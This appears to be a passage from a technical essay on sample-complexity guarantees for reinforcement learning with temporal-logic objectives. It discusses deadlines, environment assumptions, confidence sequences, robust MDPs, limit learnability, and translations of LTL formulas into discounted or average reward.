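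Each learner had to satisfy an "eventually" formula in two environments. The first was a member of the mirror-image pair, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. The second was a gridworld with sticky tiles and traps. For each p and sample size, the experimenters trained the learner repeatedly to estimate the probability that it returned an ε-optimal policy, with ε = 0.1. They continued until the standard deviation of this estimate was at most 0.01, which takes about 2,500 runs when the success rate is near one half.

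In the mirror-image environment, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the sample grew, for every value of p. Smaller values of p needed larger samples to reach the same success rate. (In the gridworld, larger values make the task harder, because p is the chance of getting stuck on a tile.) A designer who doesn't know p therefore can't tell whether, say, 10,000 samples are enough.

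The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially. The growth can't be exponential in 1/p. If it were, and the number tripled between the first two values of p, it would be more than 10²¹ times as large by the last value. Yet the experiments used settings in which all the learners converged within 100,000 steps. The description makes more sense if it refers to growth across the five values of p, each about a third of the one before. If the number of samples is proportional to 1/p, it rises by a factor of about 3.2 from each value to the next, which looks exponential when the values are evenly spaced on an axis.

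The lower bound also grows in proportion to 1/p, and a simple learner achieves it for the mirror-image pair. This learner samples the icy tile N times, chooses the direction of the flag if it has seen an exit, and otherwise picks a direction at random. It fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For a 90% success rate, it needs 16 samples at p = 0.1 and 1,609 at p = 0.001. Any additional samples a published algorithm needed would be due to the algorithm, not the theorem.

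The experiment shows that the dependence on p appears in ordinary learners at moderate values of p. It can't support the "no algorithm" part of the theorem, which rests on the proof alone.

### Is this only a worst case?

The theorem requires success in every possible environment, including ones designed to defeat the learner. That can't be the whole reason these objectives fail, because R-MAX also has to succeed in every finite environment, and it does so for discounted reward. Still, the objection that real tasks are easier than the worst case is partly right, as two standard test problems show.

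In mountain-car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The formula F goal requires only that the car eventually reach the top. Suppose the car has finitely many states and can reach the top from each of them. A policy that picks actions at random then reaches the top with probability 1, so it is optimal, and the algorithm needs no samples. The same is true of Yang's grid without the water. The theorem poses no obstacle in such environments, but the formula is nearly useless there. It gives a car that climbs the hill in a hundred steps the same value as one that takes a million years, so it isn't the true objective if the designer wants the car to climb quickly.

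The exception also requires that there be no traps. If one way of driving has a tiny chance of wrecking the engine on each attempt, and the designer doesn't know which one, the learner faces the same problem as in the mirror-image pair.

The failure is harder to excuse in cart-pole, where a cart moves left and right to balance a pole and the formula is G up, meaning that the pole stays up forever. Suppose there are two ways of balancing the pole. The first never fails, the second drops the pole with a probability of one in a million per step, and which is which depends on the motor. Under G up, the first has a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. Over a trial of 500 steps, their chances of keeping the pole up are 100% and 99.95%, so a short benchmark gives almost no information about their values under the formula. At 50 steps per second, the second way takes five and a half hours on average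 to drop the pole. With a failure rate of one in a billion per step, it takes more than seven months.

If every way of balancing carries some fixed risk per step, however small, the pole eventually falls with probability 1. Every policy then has value 0 under G up, so all policies are optimal, including one that drops the pole after one second and one that keeps it up for a year. For a physical cart, an objective with a long deadline may therefore be closer to what the designer wants than G up.

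A designer may also know that the environment is deterministic, as some simulators are. If it has finitely many states, one sample of each state-action pair then reveals the dynamics completely, and an algorithm can compute the best policy for any LTL formula. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns learners without such knowledge. But the guarantee then assumes that the environment isn't like the mirror-image pair, and the designer has to state that assumption precisely enough to calculate N, for example as a lower bound on p.

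## Getting a guarantee from assumptions or a weaker promise

A learner that knows only ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions can't give a guarantee for the icy tile, because the chance p of leaving it may be too small for a sample of any size fixed in advance to detect. To get some guarantee for "reach the flag", a designer must set a deadline, supply a fact about the environment, accept an interval that may be too wide to be useful, or accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinite training.

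### Choosing a deadline

A deadline turns an F goal into a finitary formula, and the designer can set one without knowing the environment. In bounded LTL, each operator has a step limit H. The PAC guarantee then covers the deadline version of the goal and requires as many samples as finite-horizon reward does. ORLC's bound on episodes grows at least with the square of H, so an unnecessarily long deadline substantially raises the number of episodes in the bound.

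Whether a guarantee for H steps carries over to the original task depends on the task. Every run that reaches the flag within H steps also satisfies F goal, so a policy that does so 85% of the time reaches the flag eventually at least 85% of the time. For G ¬water, the probability of staying dry for H steps is only an upper bound on the probability of staying dry forever, because the policy may walk into the water at step H + 1. For a task of this kind, H should cover the robot's whole working life.

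For F goal, the designer also wants to know how much a deadline can reduce the probability of success. Suppose some good policy takes ℓ steps on average to reach the flag, counting a run that never reaches it as 0. By Markov's inequality, this policy arrives after step H in at most a fraction ℓ/H of runs, so a deadline of ℓ/ε steps lowers its success probability by at most ε. With ℓ = 12 and ε = 0.1, that deadline is 120 steps. With ε = 0.01 it is 1,200, but a shorter deadline is often enough. If the policy always reaches the flag eventually and the average of 12 holds from every tile, at least half of the remaining runs arrive in each stretch of 24 steps, so seven stretches (168 steps) are enough.

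*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) calls ℓ the expected conditional distance. The definition counts failed runs as 0, although the name suggests an average over successful runs only, so a policy that reaches the flag on half of its runs, always at step 10, has a distance of 5. The designer supplies ℓ, and the algorithm returns a policy that is ε-optimal among those with a distance of at most ℓ. The sample bound is polynomial in ℓ, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states, actions and target states.

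The value of ℓ only describes how long the designer is willing to wait, so it can be too small but not false. If ℓ is 12 and the only safe route takes 40 steps, the promise still holds, but it compares the robot only with policies that don't use the safe route reliably. If ℓ is at least as large as the smallest distance of any optimal policy, the promise covers F goal itself, but whether ℓ is that large again depends on the environment. Svoboda and colleagues present their theorem as the first PAC result for reachability without assumptions about the environment. That's fair for their version of the task, but a plain deadline of ℓ/ε steps also needs no assumptions and gives nearly the same promise.

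They also prove that the number of wrong policies must grow with ℓ. In their example, the robot needs ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach a junction, where one action leads to the target and the other to a trap. Until the robot gets there, the learner can only guess which is which. With ℓ = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, there is at least a 10% chance that it outputs 399 or more wrong policies first. With a generative model, a learner that knows the map could sample the junction directly and find the right action in one step. ℓ can be huge even in a tiny environment. Suppose the robot must cross a row of states, and each step moves it forward with probability 0.1 and otherwise sends it back to the start. With four states it needs 1,110 steps on average, and with ten states about 1.1 billion.

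### Facts about the environment

Tomáš Brázdil and co-authors (2014) gave an algorithm with a PAC guarantee for a designer who can state a lower bound on all nonzero transition probabilities. Call it p_min. Its use is easy to see. If every possible transition has at least this probability, then a transition that never turns up in a large enough sample doesn't exist. Trying each state-action pair

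ln(|S||A|/(δ·p_min)) / p_min

times is enough to find every transition with probability at least 1 − δ. On the 16-tile grid, if slips go equally often in all four directions, p_min is 0.025. For δ = 0.1, this comes to about 415 tries per pair, or 33,000 in total.

Even a complete map doesn't determine how many samples the learner needs. Suppose that going east from the icy tile, when the move succeeds, leads to the flag nine times in ten and to the pit otherwise, and that going west does the reverse. In a second environment, the two directions are swapped. Both environments have the same map, so the learner again has to wait for exits from the tile to tell them apart, and it needs p_min to know how long to wait.

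Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use a more direct measure of how long a run takes to show its permanent behavior. Under a fixed policy, a robot in a finite environment eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. If the state includes the memory of the formula's automaton, this set determines whether the run satisfies the formula. The ε-recurrence time of a policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of such a set twice. The ε-recurrence time of an environment is the largest ε-recurrence time of any policy that chooses actions based only on the current state.

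(Two visits to each state are not quite enough for the purpose. The sequence a, a, b, b visits both states twice without showing that the robot can get from b back to a. The argument works if T leaves time for two complete rounds.)

On the original icy tile with p = 0.01, a robot that always goes east ends up on the flag and stays there. It has to leave the tile at least one step before T, so for ε = 0.05 the recurrence time is 300. The expected conditional distance is 1/p = 100. Adding a third action that leads to the pit once in a million tries drastically changes two of the three quantities, even though no sensible policy would use it.

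| Quantity | Two actions | With the useless third action |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest transition probability | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| ε-recurrence time, ε = 0.05 | 300 | about 3 million |
| Expected conditional distance | 100 | 100 |

The distance stays the same because it depends only on optimal policies, whereas the recurrence time covers bad ones too.

A designer who knows p_min can derive a limit on the recurrence time, which Perez and colleagues put at

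T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

The formula is a poor substitute for knowing T. On the icy tile with two actions, it gives 22 million instead of 300. In the paper's own gridworld, where the robot has to keep visiting two tiles without falling into a trap, T is 19 and the formula gives about 22 billion.

The ω-PAC algorithm is a variant of R-MAX. In its model, the robot is certain to satisfy the objective if it takes an action that it has tried fewer than k times in its current state. The robot returns to the start after every T steps, and the algorithm stops when the current policy can reach only well-tested states within T steps.

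With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is 6ε-optimal. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy is worse than 9ε-optimal on at most about |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps.

These bounds are polynomial but very large. In the gridworld experiment, with 12 states (including memory), four actions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theoretical value of k is about 71 million, or up to 3.4 billion samples in all. The run took 40 minutes, and the formal guarantee was only that the policy would be within 0.3 of the best. Perez and colleagues never saw a run return a suboptimal policy, and in a second experiment, on a chain of eight states, much smaller values of k usually sufficed. They conclude that the theoretical k may be larger than necessary. On the icy tile with p = 0.01, guaranteeing 0.1-optimality requires about 13 billion tries of each action, while a learner that knows it faces one of the two mirror-image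 environments needs 161.

Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu (2014) gave an earlier guarantee for LTL that depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. Their algorithm also needs the map. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) note that any bound on the mixing time computed in advance is exponential in the size of the environment. They also report that learning from p_min alone, without a separate step to find the map, takes an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples.

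Data can refute such assumptions but can't confirm them. A transition that occurs once in 100,000 tries refutes a p_min of 0.001. If runs often leave the loop they seemed to have settled into by step T, T was too short. But the dangerous error, assuming that p is much larger than it is, can go undetected. Suppose the designer sets T for p = 0.01 but the true p is 10⁻¹². Even with 13 billion tries of each action, about 97% of training runs contain no exit. In those runs, the algorithm stops on schedule and returns an arbitrary direction.

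### Average reward

Average reward per step is a scalar objective, but it fails on the icy tile just as F goal does. A guarantee for it therefore also needs a fact about the environment. Kearns and Singh used the ε-return mixing time, which is the number of steps a policy needs before its expected average reward so far is within ε of its long-run average.

Newer bounds use the span instead. The span is the difference in total reward under the best policy between the best and worst starting states, after subtracting the common long-run average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the robot can get from any tile to any other in 20 steps on average, the span is at most 20, because a robot that starts in a bad place loses at most 1 per step while moving to a better one. A designer may well know a limit on travel time like this for a warehouse or a building.

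One way to get a bound is to replace average reward with discounted reward and choose γ so that 1 − γ is about ε divided by the span. Putting this into the minimax rate for discounted reward, with an allowed error of about one span, gives |S||A| · span/ε³ samples. In 2024, Matthew Zurek and Yudong Chen improved this to

|S||A| · span / ε²

for a generative model, which is the best possible rate (up to logarithms) when the robot can get from every state to every other. For the grid with a span of 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 160,000 samples. Where the robot can get stuck for good, as on the flag or in the pit, they have to add a second quantity to the span, the expected time before it settles somewhere. On the icy tile that time is 1/p, the number the designer didn't know in the first place.

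### Reporting an interval

A designer who doesn't trust any of these numbers can use an algorithm that reports how much it has learned. Pranav Ashok, Jan Křetínský and Maximilian Weininger proposed one in 2019 that takes a time budget and returns a policy with an error interval. Yang points out that the interval may run from 0 to 1.

Methods of this kind sample the environment, compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, and find the lowest and highest values, a and b, that the best policy could have if the true probabilities lie in those intervals. The policy that guarantees a value of at least a in the worst case is then at most b − a below the best. If b − a is too large, they repeat these steps.

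The variant of the icy tile with uncertain exits shows why an interval can stay uninformative. After a million failed attempts in one direction, the learner can be fairly sure that exits on that side are rarer than about three in a million. But the value depends on how often an exit leads to the flag rather than the pit, and failed attempts give no evidence about that. Every value between 0 and 1 fits the data, so the learner is correct to report [0, 1]. The interval narrows only when the robot starts to get off the tile.

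Kueffner and colleagues found that most published versions of this loop rest on a faulty proof. A 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time if the number of samples is fixed beforehand. The loop keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough, so the number of samples depends on the data. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of t samples differs from the true mean by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√t infinitely often. Anyone who checks often enough can therefore find an interval that misses the true value. This invalidates the proofs, but it doesn't show how often the published tools were wrong in practice, because they stop when the interval is narrow, whether or not it contains the true value.

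A simple fix is to give each successive round a smaller share of the permitted error, such as δ/2, then δ/4, but this wastes data. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are infinite sequences of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value. The designer can therefore check the results at any time and stop whenever they like. One of the paper's methods tests the average value of the next state directly, without estimating transition probabilities, because planning requires only that average. The paper's tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art.

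These methods still need the map, or a p_min with which to find it. If the map is correct, a wide interval shows that the learner hasn't seen enough. But if p_min is too large, the learner may leave a rare but real transition out of the map, and the interval can then be narrow and wrong. Nobody can say in advance how many samples it will take to get a narrow interval.

### Probabilities known only within ranges

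Sometimes a designer has a range for each transition probability, from earlier data or an engineer's judgment, and wants a policy that works throughout these ranges. A robust MDP models this by assigning each state-action pair a set of possible next-state distributions. A policy's value is its worst-case probability of success over these sets.

Suppose the robot knows that east leads to the flag, and that each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. If it keeps going east forever, it reaches the flag with probability 1 for any value in that range. But if the range starts at 0, the worst-case probability of reaching the flag is 0, however narrow the range is. For open-ended objectives, whether a range includes 0 can therefore matter more than how wide it is.

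*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms that decide whether some policy succeeds with probability 1 in every case the sets allow. The algorithms cover ω-regular objectives, which include all of LTL, and for reachability they run in polynomial time for the usual kinds of sets. For problems where no policy is certain to succeed, *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact worst-case probability of success when linear inequalities describe the sets, as they do for simple ranges. It also proves that neither the robot nor the imagined adversary gains anything from memory. The worst case for an optimal policy is therefore a single fixed environment, and letting the probabilities drift within their ranges does not lower the guaranteed probability of success.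 The guarantee can still be too pessimistic, because the adversary may choose the worst slip probability on every tile at once, even if the same weather affects them all alike.

The result is a lower limit on success that holds if the true probabilities lie in the sets. It doesn't guarantee ε-optimality in the real environment, where a less cautious policy might do much better. The guarantee requires no sampling unless the sets are estimated from data, in which case the probability that they are wrong carries over to the result. If observed frequencies fall well outside a range, the set was wrong.

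### Learning in the limit

Yang's proposal for objectives that fail the test is to approach them through a sequence of objectives that pass it. For F goal, the sequence could be "reach the flag within n steps" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The designer fixes a finite set of deterministic policies, such as all those with a certain amount of memory, and learns a near-optimal one for each n in turn. An objective κ is limit PAC-learnable if there are PAC-learnable objectives κₙ such that, for every policy in the set and every ε,

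P( |κₙ(w) − κ(w)| > ε ) → 0 as n grows,

where w is the trajectory. For all large enough n, a policy in the set that is near-optimal for κₙ is then near-optimal for κ as well.

The restriction to a finite set of policies matters because a policy can stay dry for exactly n steps and then enter the water. Such a policy is optimal for the n-step version of G ¬water, so a learner that could choose from all policies might return one like it at every stage and never find a good one. A finite set contains only finitely many such policies, and a long enough deadline rules them all out. Each stage also has its own chance of failure, so the designer has to shrink δ from stage to stage for failures to stop eventually.

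Any objective that is a single limit of computable ones qualifies automatically. This covers F goal ∧ G ¬water, retracing a path of any length, and average reward. (For average reward, Yang uses discounted sums weighted by 1 − γ, but sets γ to 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0 and leaves only the first reward. It should be n/(n + 1).)

Objectives about repetition, such as "visit the flag again and again", need one limit inside another. An approximation with two cutoffs checks whether, from each of the first n₁ steps, the robot visits the flag before step n₂. Letting n₂ go to infinity first, and then n₁, gives the objective itself. A designer who uses a single sequence of approximations has to raise both cutoffs together, and can get this wrong. If n₁ = n₂ = n, the robot has no time to move after the last starting step. A robot that visits the flag at every tenth step then passes for only one n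 in ten, so its scores never converge.

Yang proves that the scores do converge if n₂/n₁ goes to infinity, for example with n₁ = n and n₂ = n². The proof bounds the probability of a wrong verdict by (1 + M)n₁/n₂, where M is the longest average wait for the next visit, taken over all tiles from which another visit is possible. For this objective, the condition is stricter than necessary, since only the gap n₂ − n₁ has to grow without limit.

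The same condition covers a harder task from Yang's thesis, in which the robot reaches the flag without touching water, retraces its path to the start, and repeats this forever. The approximation checks the round trip from each of the first n₁ steps, and Yang's bound has 2M in place of M because each trip goes out and back. The published program would reject every correct round trip because it compares the flag tile with the tile before it. Starting the comparison one step later fixes this. On the slippery grid, the guarantee holds trivially, since a slip eventually spoils a return trip and every policy therefore has value 0 and is optimal. The task makes sense only if the robot can follow at least one route without slipping. Yang also considers a version in which the robot may begin this routine at any later step, which needs a third cutoff, n₃, and also requires n₃/n₂ to go to infinity.

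Yang slightly overstates the case in describing nested limits of programs as a universal way to write objectives other than those that depend on an uncomputable constant. Some exotic objectives need limits of limits that continue beyond any finite depth, which the classical theorem behind the claim allows. LTL formulas never need more than two nested limits.

The designer still doesn't know at which stage the policies become good. With n₁ = n and n₂ = n², the bound for "visit the flag again and again" is (1 + M)/n. If M is 99, the bound falls to 0.1 at n = 1,000, but M depends on the transition probabilities, so the designer can't calculate the right n. Nor can the designer find it by waiting for the policy to stop changing. On the icy tile with p = one in a million, even the best policy meets the deadline less than 10% of the time until n is about 105,000. With ε = 0.1, the learner may return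 "west" at every stage until then, although only "east" leads to the flag.

Palasamudram and colleagues reach a similar promise for F goal in another way. They start from a PAC algorithm that needs a number such as p_min, treat that number as a guess, and refine it over time. A designer could, for example, halve the guess in each round. Once the guess falls below the true value, every later round has a PAC guarantee, but the designer cannot know whether this has happened.

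Yang argues that such a promise is still worth having, because training at least moves toward the right objective, whereas training on a badly chosen surrogate may never reach it. If a robot must be deployed on a fixed date, the promise's value depends on the task. For F goal, if the robot often reaches the goal by the deadline at some stage, that rate is a usable lower limit on how often it eventually succeeds. For "repeat forever", a finite run gives no such limit, because a robot that has completed a thousand round trips may still stop after the next one.

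## Translating a logical objective into rewards

Most researchers who train agents on LTL formulas don't invent a new learning algorithm. They translate the formula into rewards and give these to a standard algorithm, often Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience without building a model of the environment. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure in four steps:

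1. Turn the formula into an automaton that reads endless sequences of labels.
2. Run the automaton beside the environment, so that each combined state is a pair of a tile and a memory state.
3. Attach rewards to the combined states or transitions, so that a high total (roughly) means that the automaton accepts the run.
4. Run the standard algorithm on the result.

The theorem about LTL limits what such translations can achieve. Discounted reward is PAC-learnable, but F goal is not. If a translation into discounted reward came with a tolerance, known in advance, such that any policy within that tolerance of the best reward was also ε-optimal for F goal, then F goal would be PAC-learnable too. So for small enough ε, whatever tolerance is fixed in advance, there are environments where a policy is within that tolerance of the best reward but is not ε-optimal for F goal.

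### Automata for endless sequences

An automaton that reads a finite sequence can accept or reject it at the end, but an infinite sequence requires another rule. Under Büchi acceptance, some memory states count as accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it visits accepting states infinitely often. For F goal ∧ G ¬water, the three memory states from the earlier reward machine are enough, with "Arrived" as the only accepting one. If the robot reaches the flag dry and enters the water a million steps later, the automaton never returns to "Arrived". It has then visited that state only finitely many times, so it rejects the run.

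Deterministic Büchi automata can't express every formula. One example is F G up, "the pole eventually stays up forever". A deterministic Büchi automaton for this formula would have to visit an accepting state after a long enough stretch of "up", because the pole might never drop again. If the pole instead drops after each such visit and then stays up until the next one, the automaton visits accepting states infinitely often and so accepts the sequence, even though the pole never stays up forever.

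Two common remedies are Rabin automata and limit-deterministic Büchi automata. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs, each with a set of good states and a set of bad states. It accepts a sequence if, for at least one pair, the sequence visits good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton has two parts. For F G up, it stays in the first part until it jumps to the second, where it remains in an accepting state until the pole drops and then moves to a dead state. The jump is a guess that the pole won't fall again. The agent makes the jump by taking an extra action, and if it jumps too early, it fails that episode but can wait longer in the next. After the jump, the automaton is deterministic. This matters because in an ordinary nondeterministic automaton, the right choice may depend on events that haven't happened yet.

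### Four ways to pay the reward

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) uses Rabin automata. For each of the automaton's pairs of good and bad state sets, the method gives a positive reward in good states and a negative one in bad states, discounts both, and trains a separate policy. The paper proves that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, the method finds such a policy for one of the pairs, provided that the discount factor and the penalty are large enough.

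Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this can fail. One reason is that a formula can have several pairs. Suppose a robot must eventually stay on red tiles forever or on blue tiles forever, and a conveyor drops it in a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The robot always succeeds if it stays in that room. But the blue room has a one-way door to a loop of alternating red and grey tiles, on which the robot has to keep moving, and the red room has a door to a similar loop of blue and grey tiles. Under the rewards for the red pair, the robot receives a penalty at every step in the blue room but only at every second step on the loop, so it leaves the room and fails. The rewards for the blue pair cause the same mistake in the red room. Each of the two resulting policies succeeds half the time, whatever the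 discount factor and the penalty.

Hahn and colleagues instead use a limit-deterministic automaton and turn the task into reaching a single added state. After each visit to an accepting state, the run moves to the added state with probability 1 − λ. A robot that keeps visiting accepting states reaches it with probability 1. A robot that makes only n visits reaches it with probability 1 − λⁿ. With λ = 0.99, this probability is 0.01 for one visit, 0.63 for 100 and 0.99996 for 1,000. So λ has to be high enough to keep the probability low even for runs that visit accepting states many times before they stop. How many visits such runs can make depends on the transition probabilities. As Alur and colleagues point out, the designer therefore can't calculate the right λ, and in practice people use a large default value.

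This scheme doesn't discount, which causes a problem for Q-learning. In a loop without rewards, the value of each state equals the value of the next, so any common value is consistent. If the learner starts with all values at 1, nothing it observes there will lower them. (*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers environments without such loops, which the field calls end components.)

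In 2019, Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and co-authors kept discounting and gave a fixed reward for every visit to an accepting state. The total reward depends on how often the visits occur, although their frequency doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfied. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to visit an accepting state every ten steps with one that has a 50% chance of visiting at every step and a 50% chance of never visiting. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5. With a reward of 1 per visit and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the first scores about 10 and the second 50. Raising γ toward 1 doesn't help, because the second policy's score approaches five times the first's.

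### Bozkurt's two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, removed most of the effect of frequency. They use one discount factor, γ_B, in accepting states and another, γ, everywhere else:

| State s | Reward R(s) | Discount Γ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| any other | 0 | γ |

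The score of a trajectory is

R(s₀) + Γ(s₀)R(s₁) + Γ(s₀)Γ(s₁)R(s₂) + …

Both factors are below 1, and γ_B depends on γ so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0 as γ goes to 1. For example, γ_B could be 1 − √(1 − γ).

If γ were 1, only visits to accepting states would discount later rewards. A run with n visits would earn 1 − γ_Bⁿ, and a run with infinitely many visits would earn 1, however far apart they were. Setting γ slightly below 1 ensures that Q-learning converges to a unique solution. It also means that each step between visits slightly reduces the return, but the condition on the two factors keeps this reduction small compared with the reward for a visit. Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these values, the policy that visits every ten steps correctly scores higher (about 0.99) than the one that fails half the time (0.5).

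The score of every policy provably approaches its probability of success as γ goes to 1, because delay reduces the scores of successful runs less and less, and early visits add less and less to the scores of failed runs. It is enough to consider policies that choose one action for each combined state. There are finitely many of these, so their success probabilities have a smallest nonzero difference, d. Once every score is within d/2 of the true probability, no suboptimal policy can have the highest score. So there is a threshold γ′ above which training on the rewards gives an optimal policy for the formula. But d and the speed at which the scores converge both depend on the transition probabilities, so the proof doesn't give the designer a value for γ′.

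The scheme worked in two tests on a grid of 20 tiles, where the robot moved as intended 80% of the time. In the first, the robot had to settle in a safe area without entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes, it had learned to avoid a short route with a 20% risk and take a longer one that succeeds with probability 1. In the second, the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and had to notify an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this task had 47 memory states, which combined with the 20 tiles to make 940 states. Episodes lasted 100 steps in the first test and 1,000 in the second, far fewer than the horizon of about 100,000 steps that corresponds to γ = 0.99999. The tests therefore provide little evidence about environments in which success takes much longer.

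A later scheme, from *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020), makes rewards more frequent by using several sets of accepting states. It also requires a discount factor "sufficiently close to one".

### Why no discount factor is safe in advance

Suppose the robot can reach the flag in two ways. A gamble gets it there at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise drops it into a pit it can't leave. A sure route works with probability p at each step and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so it can try again. Under F goal, the sure route has a value of 1 for every p above 0, and the gamble has a value of 0.9.

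Under Bozkurt's rule, being at the flag is worth 1, because every later step is a visit to an accepting state. Each step before that multiplies the value by γ. The gamble is therefore worth 0.9γ. The value x of the sure route satisfies x = γ(p + (1 − p)x), which gives x = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)). The sure route scores higher only if

γ > (0.9 − p) / (0.9(1 − p)).

For p = 0.01, γ has to exceed 0.99888, and for p = 0.001, 0.99989. Equivalently, the horizon 1/(1 − γ) has to be greater than 9(1 − p)/p. The sure route takes 1/p steps on average, so the horizon has to be about nine times that long. The condition doesn't depend on the other discount factor, γ_B, so adjusting it can't help.

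Any γ the designer picks gives the wrong answer if p is small enough. With γ = 0.99999, this happens once p is below about 0.00009. The loss can also be much larger than 0.1. If the gamble succeeds with probability q, the nine in the condition becomes q/(1 − q), so when p is small enough, even a gamble that fails nine times in ten scores higher than the sure route.

Choosing an extremely high γ to be safe greatly increases the number of samples needed. The minimax sample complexity for discounted reward grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.99999 multiplies the number of samples by a billion for the same ε and range of rewards. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) adds that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

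### What no translation into discounted reward can do

Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of discounted reward avoids the threshold. They consider translations that may use the states, actions, labels and formula, but not the transition probabilities. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever those probabilities are, every optimal policy for the rewards is also optimal for the formula. No translation of F goal into discounted reward preserves optimality, even if the rewards may depend on the entire history.

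The proof uses an environment much like the gamble, where one door leads straight to the goal and another leads to a waiting room. Suppose the first door always works and the robot can never leave the waiting room. The rewards must then give the first door a higher score by some margin. Because of discounting, this margin depends almost entirely on the first t steps, for some t. Now suppose that at each step the robot has a tiny probability of moving from the waiting room to the goal. It will almost certainly still be in the waiting room after t steps, so the second door's score barely changes. The first door therefore keeps the higher score even if it now fails occasionally, even though only the second door reaches the goal with certainty.

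Alur and colleagues then allow changes to the environment. The learner must be able to simulate the changed version without knowing the transition probabilities, using at most one real step for each simulated step. Hahn's added state meets these conditions. Bozkurt's scheme does too, because the learner can replace the two discount factors with a single factor of 0.99999 and about a 1% chance of ending the run at each accepting state. Both schemes preserve optimality only when λ or γ is high enough for the particular environment.

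A learner usually finds only a near-optimal policy, so a reduction must also preserve near-optimality. Alur and colleagues call a reduction robust if, for every ε, there is some ε′ such that every ε′-optimal policy for the new objective corresponds to an ε-optimal policy for the formula. They prove that no robust reduction of this step-by-step kind exists from "always stay safe" to discounted reward.

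Suppose a robot stands on a tile where waiting is safe and jumping always ends in the water. In a second environment, the probabilities differ by a tiny amount, so that waiting has a small risk at each step and a jump has an equally small chance of reaching an island that is dry forever. A robot that waits forever in the second environment eventually gets wet with certainty, so the best policy is to jump. The reduction gives the same rewards in both environments because it doesn't use the probabilities. By the simulation lemma, if the change is small enough, a policy that is best for discounted reward in the second environment is near-optimal for it in the first. If the reduction were robust, jumping would therefore be near-optimal for staying dry in the first environment. But jumping always fails there, so the reduction isn't robust.

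### The safety theorem and the LTL theorem

Alur and colleagues also prove directly that no algorithm has a PAC-MDP guarantee for safety formulas. If an algorithm outputs at most N bad policies with high probability, then most of its first 2N + 1 policies must be good. Now take two environments that each have one perfectly safe action and one that carries a small risk at each step, and that differ only in which action is safe. If the risk is small enough, the learner will probably see the same transitions in both environments while it produces those 2N + 1 policies. But a majority of them can't be good in each environment, because no policy is near-optimal in both.

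This theorem concerns "always" and, with a small change to the proof, "eventually". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* covers every LTL formula and shows which ones are learnable. Its negative result is also stronger, because it rules out a guarantee of even one good final policy for a learner with a generative model. Alur and colleagues rule out a bound on the number of bad policies for a learner that has to act from the starting state. A footnote in the LTL paper calls their result a weaker version of its own, which seems fair. Their result also rules out bounds that aren't polynomial, but so does the proof for LTL.

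The safety theorem doesn't imply the theorem about robust reductions, because the tolerance ε′ is allowed to depend on the transition probabilities and a PAC bound is not. The safety theorem therefore didn't rule out a robust reduction to an objective other than discounted reward.

### A translation into average reward

Average reward per step doesn't discount later rewards. For F goal, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot reaches the flag, so the expected long-run average equals the probability of success. Alur and colleagues note that this approach works for both "eventually" and "always".

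Translating G F check ("check infinitely often") into an average reward fails if the reward machine reads only labels. If checks continue forever but become ever rarer, the average reward approaches that of a run without any checks. A policy that is certain to keep checking, but seldom does, can therefore score lower than one that checks constantly but may fail the objective. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could preserve optimality for all of LTL.

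*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) showed that a logical objective can be translated into average rewards. The translation needs memory, even when the environment is known. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the rewards don't depend on what the car has already done, a car that stops there once and then drives around forever has the same average reward as one that never stops, because a single visit has no effect on the long-run average.

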